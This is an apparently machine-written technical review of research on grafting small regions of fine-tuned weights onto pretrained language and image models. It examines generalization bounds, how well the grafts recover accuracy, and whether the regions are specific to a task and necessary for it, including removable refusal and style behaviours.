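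A recent result for a much larger model gives an idea of the compression required. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained the four-billion-weight Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with checkable answers, then taught a second copy to imitate the trained model using a tiny weight update stored at about 2.3 bits per value. With roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million training prompts, the bound guaranteed an accuracy 6–11 points below the second copy's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's. The bound depends only on the compact second copy, so the first stage of training has no tight limit on capacity, as in grafting.

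Even a good bound for a graft would not directly cover the fully fine-tuned model. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound a full model's error by taking the bound for a stand-in model and adding the rate at which the two disagree on unlabelled data. The QNLI graft has a 15.3% error rate and disagrees with its fine-tuned model on 11.1% of inputs, so the fine-tuned model's error can be at most 26.4%, before allowing for sampling. Its actual error is 12.0%. Using stand-ins of about 2 kilobytes, Bazinet and colleagues obtained informative bounds for full versions of GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained to classify Amazon reviews. A 32-bit graft would take up about 50 kilobytes.

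### The measured gap

Since the calculated bound is vacuous, the argument depends on the measured train–test gap. Panigrahi and colleagues report that a graft of about 5,000 weights has a gap of around one point in the 4096-shot setting. Re-training the region also keeps the gap to about one point or less once there are a few thousand examples. Full fine-tuning on QNLI has a gap of at least 12 points.

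The theorem, however, concerns the largest gap among all models that change only the region, while the measurements cover only the models that training found. Panigrahi and colleagues argue that the re-trained model should have nearly the largest gap, because training fits it to the examples as closely as possible. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because the region might also allow settings that fit the training examples equally well but do much worse on new ones, and training may tend to avoid those settings.

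Shuffling the QNLI labels and re-training only the region would be a good test of whether the region can memorise much. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains the classical prediction that if the set of available models is simple, the training error on random labels must stay high. A training accuracy not far above 50% would be good evidence that the region can't memorise much. If the region fitted the shuffled labels well, its small gap on the real task would need another explanation. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report this experiment.

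A small gap also doesn't guarantee a low test error. The fully fine-tuned QNLI model has a larger gap than the graft, yet it is 3.3 points more accurate on new examples. The measurements suggest that a model too constrained to fit its training set perfectly can still reach 84.7% accuracy, and therefore that most of full fine-tuning's success doesn't depend on memorising examples. The remaining 3.3 points still need an explanation. The theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, so it can't explain why grafts transfer better to other datasets.

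### Skills learned early in training

If full fine-tuning learns the general skill first and the details of individual examples later, a small region might capture mainly what is learned early. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this on SST-2, QNLI, SNLI and MNLI. For each task, they chose the point in training where training and test accuracy began to diverge, which was after 500 steps for SST-2, 2,000 for QNLI and MNLI, and 3,000 for SNLI. They then searched for regions of several sizes that reproduced the model's answers at that point.

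Panigrahi and colleagues kept those regions fixed and grafted their values from each saved version of the model, across the whole training run, onto the pretrained network. The grafts' accuracy rose along with the full model's early in training, then levelled off sooner. They conclude that fine-tuning learns "core" skills first.

They compare this with the findings in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019). Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained networks from random weights, mostly on images, and measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. In one image task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's success at the end of the first phase of training, compared with 31% of the success of an equally accurate classifier with random errors. The network kept this simple component even after it had fitted all the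 training data.

The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because a graft with few changed weights can still compute a complicated function of its input, which a linear classifier cannot. The levelling-off may also come partly from how the experiment chose the regions. A region selected to match the model after 2,000 steps might not include weights that become useful later. The experiment could be repeated with regions selected at the end of training. If those regions also stopped improving early, that would be much stronger evidence that the skill itself develops first.

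## A second team's version on language and image models

He and colleagues repeated the grafting experiments on RoBERTa, CLIP and GPT2-XL with a modified mask search. They wanted to use the masks to merge several fine-tuned models into one network, where small regions help because the regions for different tasks then rarely overlap. Their grafts recover almost all of the fine-tuned accuracy on text and image classification, but the regions contain 1% of the weights, about a hundred times the share in the 2023 RoBERTa regions.

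### A penalty instead of early stopping

The search solves

minimise L(θ_pre + σ(S) ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)) + λ‖σ(S)‖₁

and then rounds each σ(S_i) to 0 or 1. The first term is the task loss of the partly grafted model. Every σ(S_i) is positive, so the second term is λ times the sum of the mask entries, which stands in for the size of the region.

The slope of this objective for one entry is (g_i δ_i + λ) σ′(S_i), where g_i δ_i is again the estimated change in the loss from copying weight i. Gradient descent therefore raises a mask entry only if copying the weight is estimated to lower the loss by more than λ. In the four-weight example, the 2023 search kept weight 1 because copying it helped very slightly. With λ = 0.1, the penalised search would drop weight 1 and keep only weight 2, which is the best single-weight region.

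He and colleagues also call their mask formula more straightforward, since the mask is just σ(S), while the 2023 search flips the entries of a fixed starting mask. The two formulas differ only in notation, because 1 − σ(S) = σ(−S). They can express the same masks, and a gradient step on the task loss changes the mask in the same way under both. The practical differences are in the other settings.

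| | 2023 search | Penalised search |
|---|---|---|
| Control of region size | small starting mask, few steps | penalty with λ = 0.00001 |
| Initial mask entries | near 1 for the weights that moved most, near 0 for the rest | 0.95 for the weights that moved most, 0.5 for the rest |
| Learning rate | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| Search on a two-label task, 64-shot | 100 steps of 128 examples | 80 steps of 16 examples |
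| Conversion to zeros and ones | not described | rounding |
| Usual region size in RoBERTa | 0.01% | 1% |

S starts at 3 for the weights that changed most in fine-tuning and at 0 for the others. As described, the penalised search begins with most weights halfway between their pretrained and fine-tuned values and mainly removes weights from that blend, while the 2023 search mainly adds weights.

### Accuracy recovered by 1% regions

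The twelve language tasks are those of the 2023 experiments, excluding AG News. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models average 81.1% on them, and their grafts average 80.4%. Grafts recover 99.1% of the fine-tuned score on average, and the lowest share is 97.3%, on MRPC.

The MRPC result is weak evidence about the skill, because the fine-tuned model's F1 of 76.6 is below the roughly 81 that always answering "equivalent" would score. The QNLI result is more informative. If the pretrained model again scores about 50.7%, fine-tuning adds 25.7 points and the graft keeps 24.4 of them, or 95%.

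A much smaller region than 1% is enough for most of this recovery. In the 2023 paper's 64-shot setting, the fine-tuned models average 81.3% on the same twelve tasks, almost the same as here. The 0.01% grafts average 79.2%, a recovery of 97.4%, so a region a hundred times larger adds less than two percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two teams fine-tuned their own models. But Panigrahi and colleagues also tried 1% regions on four tasks in the 4096-shot setting, and those recovered about 99% too.

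For images, He and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, fine-tuned separately on eight tasks, including satellite photographs, traffic signs, textures and handwritten digits. The fine-tuned models average 90.5% accuracy and the grafted models 89.5%, so grafting recovers 98.9% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Recovery ranges from 97.0% on SUN397, a set of scenes in 397 categories, to 99.9% on the digits.

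CLIP can do part of these tasks without fine-tuning, so the share of the gain recovered is again a stricter test. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a larger version of CLIP, which average 64.8% on the same eight tasks before fine-tuning. If the smaller version starts no higher than that, its grafts recover at least 96% of the gain. This is good evidence that grafting works beyond text classification.

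The GPT2-XL results are much weaker. For these, He and colleagues took three fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and tested each on a different benchmark. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ARC contains grade-school science questions.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | Graft, 1% | Share of fine-tuned score |
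|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 27.3 | 26.4 | 96.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 48.8 | 43.6 | 89.3% |
| ARC | 47.2 | 47.5 | 100.7% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. The fine-tuned model scores only 2.3 points above that, and the graft scores 1.4 points above it. A graft that transferred nothing could still "recover" more than 90% of the fine-tuned score by guessing.

Fine-tuning may have added little, judging by scores for other sizes of GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists 26.1% on MMLU and 38.7% on TruthfulQA for GPT-2 Large without fine-tuning. Hugging Face's page of the same title lists 25.8% and 40.7% for the small GPT-2. If GPT2-XL starts at a similar level, the model fine-tuned for MMLU gained only a point or so, too little to test a graft. On TruthfulQA, the graft would keep between a third and a half of the gain, far less than the 89% in the table suggests.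 The ARC graft may have recovered the whole gain, but without a score for the pretrained model, we can't tell how large that gain was.

He and colleagues had trouble finding suitable models. They tested dozens of fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, and most were not noticeably better than the pretrained model at their own tasks. They attribute the weaker grafts to the data used for the mask search. To avoid fitting masks to the test questions, they used other datasets with similar purposes, such as general instructions in place of MMLU. The loss on TruthfulQA could come from this substitution or from a skill spread over more than 1% of the weights.

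### The two searches compared directly

He and colleagues also ran the 2023 search on their own RoBERTa and CLIP models. The table gives average scores in percent, first for separate grafts and then for a single network that combines the regions for all tasks.

| | Fine-tuned | Penalised search | 2023 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve language tasks, separate grafts | 81.1 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| Twelve language tasks, merged | – | 75.9 | 76.3 |
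| Eight image tasks, separate grafts | 90.5 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| Eight image tasks, merged | – | 79.9 | 78.1 |

He and colleagues conclude that their search outperforms the older one for both language and images. For language, the evidence doesn't support this. The older search does better on seven of the twelve tasks. The new one's average is 0.3 points higher, but without TREC, where it scores 91.8% and the older search 88.4%, the two averages are within a tenth of a point of each other. After merging, the older search is slightly ahead, although the paper describes the merged results as similar. It doesn't report how much scores varied between runs, but in the 2023 experiments the 64-shot scores of most grafts varied by a point or more.

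The image results are more convincing. The penalised search does better than the older search on seven of the eight tasks and ties on SUN397. On traffic signs, its graft gets 2.7% of the images wrong, compared with 6.8% for the older search.

The reason for the advantage is less clear. He and colleagues suggest that early stopping leaves the 2023 masks incompletely optimised. That criticism is reasonable in principle, but on a two-label language task the penalised search takes 80 steps, fewer than the 100 in the original 2023 experiments.

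The published settings also suggest that the penalised search may settle most of the mask almost immediately. For a weight outside the starting mask, S is 0 and the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25, so the penalty alone changes S in the first step by

−10⁷ × 0.00001 × 0.25 = −25

At S = −25, the mask entry is about 10⁻¹¹ and the sigmoid is so flat that later steps can't bring the weight back. A weight could still be selected only if its estimated benefit on the first 16 examples offset most of that push. If the code follows the printed formula and settings, the procedure is closer to a one-step cutoff on g_i δ_i than to a thorough optimisation.

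The comparison also doesn't report the size of the regions the older search found. If they were much smaller than 1%, the older search had a harder task. If it used settings chosen for RoBERTa, they may also have worked poorly for CLIP. Running both searches at several matched region sizes, with the learning rate tuned for each, would show whether the penalty itself helps.

### What CLIP implies about AdamW

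The CLIP models were trained with AdamW, the optimiser that left no small working regions in the single-task RoBERTa experiments. He and colleagues used models released by Ilharco and colleagues, who had fine-tuned CLIP on one task at a time, for 2,000 steps of 128 images, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Ilharco and colleagues describe no ℓ1 penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. They used weight decay, but that pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

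So ordinary AdamW training on a single task can produce a model with a good 1% region, even without the ℓ1 penalty. Even the 2023 search recovers about 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy on these models, though the sizes of the regions it finds aren't stated.

This doesn't overturn the RoBERTa finding, because nobody has reported 0.01% grafts for these CLIP models. AdamW could spread a skill over hundreds of thousands of weights, too many for a 0.01% region but few enough for a 1% region. Training length may also matter. With this learning rate and schedule, most CLIP weights could have moved by only about 0.01 in total, and a graft may work better when the changes it leaves out are small. Shrinking the CLIP regions step by step from 1% to 0.01% would be an easy test.

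There is also some doubt about which optimiser was used to train the RoBERTa models in the newer experiments. He and colleagues say that they followed the 2023 procedure and used SGD, but their learning rate of 0.00002 is typical of AdamW and 50 to 500 times smaller than the rates Panigrahi and colleagues used with SGD. Either the optimiser or the learning rate may be a mistake. If the optimiser was AdamW, the RoBERTa results would also be evidence against a general AdamW failure.

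The available evidence for larger language models is indirect. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights, using AdamW for the supervised training. Networks merged from learned masks kept an average of 89.7% of the separate models' performance, the highest overall score of the methods they compared. This figure includes the performance lost by combining five skills in one network, and they don't report grafts for single skills.

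They also tried a version that needs no training data and copies the weights that moved most. It scored almost as well, at 89.1%, but needed regions of more than 10% of the weights, compared with 5% in the RoBERTa and CLIP experiments. They suggest that larger models spread knowledge more widely, so the necessary region may grow with the model. But this result comes from the cruder selection rule, and learning a mask might still yield a much smaller region.

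### The concentration in LayerNorm

He and colleagues report that most of the localised regions are concentrated in the LayerNorm weights in RoBERTa, GPT2-XL and CLIP. This partly agrees with the 2023 regions, in which LayerNorm was one of three prominent kinds of weight. The selected layers vary by task but rarely include the early ones.

Zhao (2025), one of the researchers, explains in the slides *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* that the plotted percentages are the share of each component's weights that the mask selects. They are easy to misread as the share of the region that lies in each component.

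RoBERTa-base has about 37,000 LayerNorm weights. Even if the mask selected all of them, they would make up just over 4% of the 850,000 weights in a 1% region. The finding therefore means that a LayerNorm weight is much more likely to be selected than a weight in one of the large matrices.

He et al. suggest that LayerNorm has to adjust because the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data. A simpler possible explanation, which also applies to the 2023 regions, is that each LayerNorm weight affects many later computations. Neither explanation shows that LayerNorm weights hold most of the skill. One could test that by grafting only the selected LayerNorm weights, and then only the rest of the region.

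### Data, computation and storage

The mask search needs little labelled data. He and colleagues used 64 examples per class for their main language results, but as few as eight were enough to beat their data-free version, which copies the 5% of weights that changed most in fine-tuning. They measured this on merged networks, so the result doesn't show how well a single graft performs with eight examples per class. More data kept helping, and image scores were still rising at 512 examples per class. Even eight per class can require many labelled images when a dataset has many classes. SUN397, with 397 classes, would need 3,176.

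Finding and combining the masks for all twelve RoBERTa tasks took about 85 minutes, or roughly seven minutes per task. Memory is a bigger obstacle for large models. In *MergeBench*, the mask search's peak memory use was comparable to that of full fine-tuning.

According to He and colleagues, a RoBERTa-base model takes about 650 MB to store, while a graft containing the weight changes in a 1% region takes about 7 MB. Storing 850,000 changes as 32-bit numbers takes 3.4 MB, and recording their positions with another 32 bits each brings the total to 6.8 MB, which matches the reported figure after rounding.

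The storage saved depends on how many tasks share one pretrained network, because a graft can't be used without it. For one task, the network and its graft take up 657 MB, slightly more than the fine-tuned model alone. For twelve tasks, the network and all the grafts take up about 734 MB, compared with 7.8 GB for twelve complete fine-tuned models.

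## Whether the region holds only the skill, and all of it

When a graft recovers a task's accuracy, its region is sufficient, meaning that copying those weights gives the pretrained network the skill. The recovered accuracy doesn't show that the region is specific (copying it gives the network little besides the skill) or necessary (resetting it to its pretrained values removes the skill from the fine-tuned model).

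The difference is easiest to see with redundant weights. Suppose a model adds two weighted inputs and labels a film review positive if the sum is above 1. Both inputs are 1 for a good review and 0 for a bad one. The pretrained weights are (0, 0), so the model labels every review negative. Fine-tuning changes them to (2, 2).

| Model | Weights | Score for a good review | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
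| Pretrained | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| Fine-tuned | (2, 2) | 4 | yes |
| Graft of weight 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | yes |
| Fine-tuned, with weight 1 reset | (0, 2) | 2 | yes |
| Fine-tuned, with both weights reset | (0, 0) | 0 | no |

Weight 1 is sufficient but not necessary, because weight 2 is also sufficient on its own. If the cutoff were 3 instead of 1, both weights would be necessary and neither sufficient. If weight 1 also helped the model recognise questions, copying it would transfer that ability too, so weight 1 wouldn't be specific to reviews.

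A mask search can easily leave out redundant weights, because copying one useful weight reduces the benefit of adding the next. In the earlier four-weight example, a short search that starts with weight 1 may stop before adding weight 2.

### One model trained on eight tasks

To test whether a region holds only one task's skill, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa-base model on eight datasets at once, in the 4096-shot setting. The datasets cover inference, sentiment, paraphrase detection and classification. Each training batch came from a randomly chosen dataset, and training ran for eight times as many steps as for a single task. The model was about as accurate on each task as a model trained on that task alone. The researchers then searched its weights to find a separate region for each task.

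They grafted each region onto the pretrained network and tested the result on all eight tasks. They measured the relative gain, (A_graft − A_pre) / (A_ft − A_pre). This is the same measure as before, except that A_ft is now the score of the model trained on all eight tasks. If each region held all of the skill for its own task and none for the others, its relative gain would be 1 on its own task and 0 on the other seven.

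Most regions came fairly close to this pattern, each helping with its own task and a few similar ones. SST-2 and CR, which both contain reviews, helped each other, as did the inference tasks SNLI and MNLI. The region for MRPC helped with the other paraphrase task, QQP, but QQP's region did not help with MRPC. QNLI's region also helped with QQP, presumably because both tasks involve questions.

The regions therefore seem to be specific to a kind of task, not to one dataset. Each search minimised the loss on one task without discouraging the region from helping with others, so the method did not force this specificity. But similar tasks tend to have similar prompts. A region that mainly taught the network how to choose between "great" and "terrible" after "It was" would help with both SST-2 and CR. Testing the grafts with reworded prompts would help separate the skill from the format.

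Relative gain is also a noisy measure when fine-tuning adds little accuracy. Based on the single-task scores, fine-tuning adds about 14.5 points on SST-2 and 37 on QNLI, so a one-point change in accuracy changes relative gain by about 7 percentage points on SST-2 but less than 3 on QNLI.

The regions for different tasks shared very few weights, although those for similar tasks shared slightly more than those for unrelated tasks. Low overlap is weaker evidence than the transfer results that each region is specific to its task, because two separate sets of weights can do the same job.

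The separation between tasks partly depends on the search settings. When the searches started from a shared mask instead of an empty one, the regions still helped mainly with their own and similar tasks, but this pattern weakened as the shared mask grew. The pattern also held with AdamW.

### Combining regions

Panigrahi and colleagues also combined the regions of several tasks and grafted the union onto the pretrained network. A weight that appears in two regions has the same value in both, because all the values come from the same fine-tuned model. The combination could still fail, because each region was found without the others' changes in place, and those changes alter the inputs to its weights.

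They tried this with five groups of tasks. The combined grafts kept around 70% of the accuracy gain on the tasks in the group and on related tasks, and much less on the others. Taking ten more gradient steps on the combined region to lower the group's total loss raised the figure to about 80% and had little effect on the other tasks. They write the loss as a function of the mask, so these steps presumably changed the mask, not the copied values.

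If the eight-task model scores about 88% on QNLI, as the single-task model does, a graft that keeps 70% of the gain would score about 77%, or 11 points lower. One that keeps 80% would score just over 80%, compared with 84.7% for the single-task QNLI graft. Regions can therefore work together without being trained to, but they also interfere with one another.

Even so, unions could be useful when someone needs models for many combinations of tasks. Eight tasks have 255 non-empty subsets, and training a model for each would be very expensive. Unions require only eight regions, one for each task.

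The experiment does not measure effects outside these tasks. Grafting a region could leave the other seven scores unchanged and still alter RoBERTa's ability to predict hidden words in ordinary text. Measuring this ability before and after grafting would be a simple further check of specificity.

### Learning three tasks in sequence

If each skill has its own region, a network should be able to learn a new task without losing an old one. Panigrahi and colleagues tried this with QNLI, AG News and SST-2, in that order:

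1. They fine-tuned a separate model on each task and found its region, of around 5,000 weights.
2. They went through the tasks in order, training only the weights in each task's region that did not belong to an earlier task's region.
3. To test a task, they started from the pretrained network and copied in the trained weights for that task and the tasks before it.

The table gives accuracy in percent after training on all three tasks.

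| Method | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Training the regions in sequence | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

With ordinary training, the model loses 20.5 points on QNLI by the time it has learned the other two tasks. Since the pretrained model scores about 50.7%, this leaves 45% of the original gain. The region method keeps 96% of that gain.

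Forgetting QNLI is impossible with this method, though, because later tasks never change the weights in QNLI's graft. The QNLI score therefore shows how well a small region can learn the task, which the re-training experiments had already measured. The AG News score is more informative. It is 2.3 points below the separate model's, so training a small region with QNLI's weights already in place lowers performance modestly.

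Any three sets of weights that don't overlap would prevent forgetting in the same way. As with re-training, Panigrahi and colleagues don't compare their regions with random sets of the same size. The experiment therefore shows that keeping tasks in separate weights prevents forgetting, but not that the learned regions are the right weights to use.

The main practical drawback is that each task needs its own graft. Whoever runs the model has to know which task an input belongs to, reset the network to its pretrained weights, and copy in the right values. Finding the regions also takes a full fine-tuning run for each task before the sequential training begins. But each new task adds only about 5,000 stored values, compared with roughly 100 million for a complete model.

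If the regions were perfectly specific, one network containing all three would do all three tasks without this switching, because the weights for AG News and SST-2 would have no effect on QNLI. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether grafting can produce such a network, and they don't report how well a network with all three regions does on QNLI.

### Resetting the region

To test whether a region is necessary, one would keep the fine-tuned model and return only the region to its pretrained values:

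θ_ft − γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre) = θ_pre + (1 − γ) ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

The right side is the graft of every weight outside the region. If the QNLI model fell from 88% to about 51% with this graft, the region would be necessary for the task. If it stayed near 88%, the other 99.99% of the weights would contain another way to do the task.

Panigrahi and colleagues did not report this test for any task, although it needs only one run through the test data and no training. They mention unlearning, the deliberate removal of an ability, as a possible future use. Resetting a region would remove an ability only if the region were necessary for it.

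Other results in the paper suggest that the skill might survive without the region. On QQP, a learned region with 1% of the weights recovers 97% of the gain from fine-tuning, and a region of the same size chosen by the FISH mask recovers 87%. Each region has about 850,000 weights, but they share only about 38,000, or 2.3% of the distinct weights in the two regions combined. Two mostly different sets of weights can therefore each provide most of the skill. The shared weights might still be essential to both, since far smaller regions are often sufficient. Removing them from the FISH region and testing the graft again would show whether they are.

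The closest test on large language models sets weights to zero instead of resetting them. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights behind coding ability in three instruction-tuned models. They scored each weight by the absolute value of its product with the slope of the loss on code, which is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They took the highest-scoring weights and dropped any that also scored highly on Wikipedia text.

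They then zeroed the remaining weights, which made up at most 0.5% of those in the models' layers. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other weights, matched by size and by weight matrix. The table gives percentage scores on HumanEval (164 Python problems), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense).

| Model | Test | Intact | Coding region zeroed | Control weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
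| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 |
| | GSM8K | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| | HellaSwag | 78.6 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval | 38.4 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| | GSM8K | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| | HellaSwag | 82.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 48.8 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| | GSM8K | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| | HellaSwag | 69.2 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

All three models failed every coding problem, while the controls kept most of their coding ability. The evidence that the regions are necessary for coding is stronger than the evidence that they are specific to it. In the larger Llama model, the mathematics score fell by 63.5 points, compared with 7 for the control. In the other two models, intervening on the coding region lowered the mathematics score by only 7 or 8 points more than the control did. Kum and colleagues describe the regions as biased towards code but not exclusive to it.

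Unlike resetting a graft, setting a weight to zero also erases its pretrained value, so the result can't show what fine-tuning added. On HumanEval, one misplaced symbol can make a whole program fail, so a model that lost its command of Python syntax might fail even if it could still work out a solution. Kum and colleagues did not copy the regions into another model, so they did not test whether the regions are sufficient.

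Their work also shows that more than one region can be necessary for the same skill. They made 21 altered versions of the models by storing the weights in fewer bits, removing some weights, or training with LoRA. When they repeated the selection on each version, the new region typically contained only about 60% of the original, and in one case 22%. Yet zeroing either region removed all or nearly all of the coding ability in almost every version. This is possible because a skill that depends on a chain of steps can fail at any of them.

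### Swapping weights at chosen word positions

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, did reset fine-tuned weights to their pretrained values, but only at some positions in a sentence. They wanted to find out where a language model retrieves a newly learned fact. A language model uses the same weights to process every word piece, so an ordinary graft changes the computation throughout the sentence. In their version, the mask depends on the position, t, as well as the weight matrix, c:

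θ_c(t) = θ_ft,c if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_pre,c if γ_c(t) = 0

For example, the model might use fine-tuned weights while processing an actor's name and pretrained weights for the rest of the sentence. At later positions, it can still use what the fine-tuned weights computed at the name.

The more common technique, activation patching, replaces a model's intermediate results instead of its weights. This also overwrites any information that already reached that point, which makes it hard to tell whether a part of the network retrieves a fact or merely passes it on. Swapping weights leaves the earlier results in place.

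Nief and colleagues used four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. They invented 1,000 films, each with two co-stars, and used templates to write roughly ten short texts on each film. They fine-tuned the models on these texts for up to ten passes. In a typical test, the model has to name the co-star after the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counts as correct if the start of the right name is among the model's five most probable next word pieces.

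| Positions that use fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last position | close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| Last position only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everywhere except the last position | near zero in three models, much higher in GPT-2 XL |
| Everywhere except the name and the last position | near zero in all four models |

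*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (ICLR 2026) concludes that the models have two routes to the fact. In the "enrichment" route, the model adds the fact to its internal representation of the actor while it processes the name. In the "recall" route, it retrieves the fact at the last position, just before it answers. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. The last row of the table shows that at least one of them is necessary.

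The models differ in how redundant the routes are. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, resetting the last position alone almost eliminates correct answers to this kind of sentence, so the fine-tuned weights are necessary at that position. GPT-2 XL can often still answer after the same reset, which is good evidence of a second route. The amount of training also matters. When Gemma was trained with a learning rate ten times lower and some ordinary text mixed in, it showed the same overall pattern, but each route was weaker by itself.

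Counting a prediction as correct whenever the right name is among the model's top five choices makes a single route look more reliable than it is. Nief and colleagues print five randomly chosen predictions from Gemma with only the last position swapped. Four count as correct, but the right name is the model's first choice in only one of them. In another, the model gives "John" a probability of 90% and the right name 0.8%.

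Researchers compared two fine-tuned models to find which parts of the network retrieve the fact at the last position. Language models that learn "A starred with B" usually fail to learn "B starred with A", so the researchers trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both orders. They then tested the models on the order that only the second had been trained on. The first model had learned how to answer this type of question but not the answers.

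They copied parts of the second model into the first at the last position. In Gemma and Llama, copying the feed-forward parts and attention's output matrices from the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. Leaving out the output matrices lowered top-5 accuracy by 29%.

The results also partly hold for natural text. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus five rewritten versions of each article. Using fine-tuned weights at the name and the last position again nearly matched full fine-tuning, and using them everywhere else did no better than the pretrained model. Each route alone was weaker than it had been with the invented films, and twenty articles is a small sample.

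These experiments show that a fine-tuned model can have more than one route to an answer, but they don't show whether a small region is necessary. Each position test swaps every weight in the network, and both routes use the same weight matrices. Resetting a few thousand weights at every position might therefore break both routes or neither, and nobody has reported trying it on these models.

### Training the mask and the weight change together

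One can avoid the question of necessity by training the model so that nothing outside the region changes. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* does this by starting from an ordinary fine-tuned model and adjusting the mask and the weight change together:

minimise Σ σ(S_i) over S and Δ, subject to L_task ≤ ε

Δ is the weight change, ε is the highest loss allowed, and each S_i controls one row or column of a weight matrix. A weight keeps its change only if its row and column are both on; otherwise it takes its base-model value. The method increases the pressure to shrink the region while the loss is below ε and reduces it when the loss rises above ε.

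Switching off the region in the finished model restores the base model exactly, so the region is necessary by construction. The same is true of any grafted model, because only its region differs from the pretrained network. Someone who wants a removable skill can therefore use the graft in place of the fine-tuned model. Joint training can make the region smaller, but it doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning stored the skill, because it changes the weights while compressing them.

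The researchers trained four models on three behaviours, with 5,000 examples of each. They report sparsity as the share of the mask that is off, so the region size in the table is 100% minus that figure.

| Model | Always answering "I don't know" | Refusing harmful requests | Writing like Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.0% | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.6% | 18.6% | 45.5% |
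| Mistral-7B | 23.3% | 40.7% | 49.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 61.7% | 15.6% | 70.1% |

If these percentages count rows and columns instead of individual weights, the true regions are smaller. If a random 20% of the rows and 20% of the columns were turned on, only 4% of the weights would keep their changes.

The compressed models kept the two simpler behaviours well, giving the fixed answer at least 97.5% of the time and keeping 91–97% of the increase in refusals. They kept only 28–66% of the improvement in Shakespearean style, as scored by another language model, even with larger regions. The researchers conclude that style is spread more widely through the network.

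That conclusion is plausible, but most of the comparisons are uneven because the runs allowed different increases in the loss. The limit was 1% for style in every model, 30% for the fixed answer, and between 1% and 50% for refusals. The fairest comparison is within Qwen, which had a 1% limit for both refusals and style and needed a region more than twice as large for style. The limit strongly affects the region's size. Raising it from 0.05% to 10% shrank Qwen's region for refusals from 28.0% to 9.4%, although the grafted model's outputs then differed more from the fine-tuned model's.

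The compressed models also offer some evidence that the region is specific to the skill. Training Mistral to refuse harmful requests lowered its MMLU score from 59.8% to 50.1%, but the compressed version scored 57.0%. In Qwen, the same training raised the score from 40.3% to 46.0%, and the compressed version scored 42.2%. In both cases, compression kept most of the refusals and removed much of the training's side effect on MMLU scores.

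To test whether joint training matters, the researchers also kept the fine-tuned weights fixed and learned only the mask, as in ordinary grafting. They did this for refusals in the DeepSeek model, with two different losses.

| Method | Share of the mask off | Region size | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and weight change together | 81.4% | 18.6% | 96.5% |
| Mask only, trained on example answers | 28.4% | 71.6% | 99.0% |
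| Mask only, trained to match the fine-tuned model | 33.7% | 66.3% | 98.0% |

Joint training reached 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity of mask-only training, with a region less than a third as large. This is probably because joint training lets the remaining weights adjust when a row or column is switched off, whereas a fixed weight change can't make up for the missing part. The comparison covers only one model and one behaviour, and the mask-only models refused slightly more often, so the two methods weren't compared at exactly the same performance.

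The mask-only regions are thousands of times larger, as a share of the network, than the 2023 regions. Part of the difference must come from switching whole rows and columns. Spreading 8,500 weights evenly over RoBERTa-base's 72 large matrices would put about 120 in each. If those 120 were all in different rows and columns, a row-and-column mask would have to switch on up to 14,400 weights to include them. Learning a mask over individual weights in the same DeepSeek model would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the model and the behaviour.
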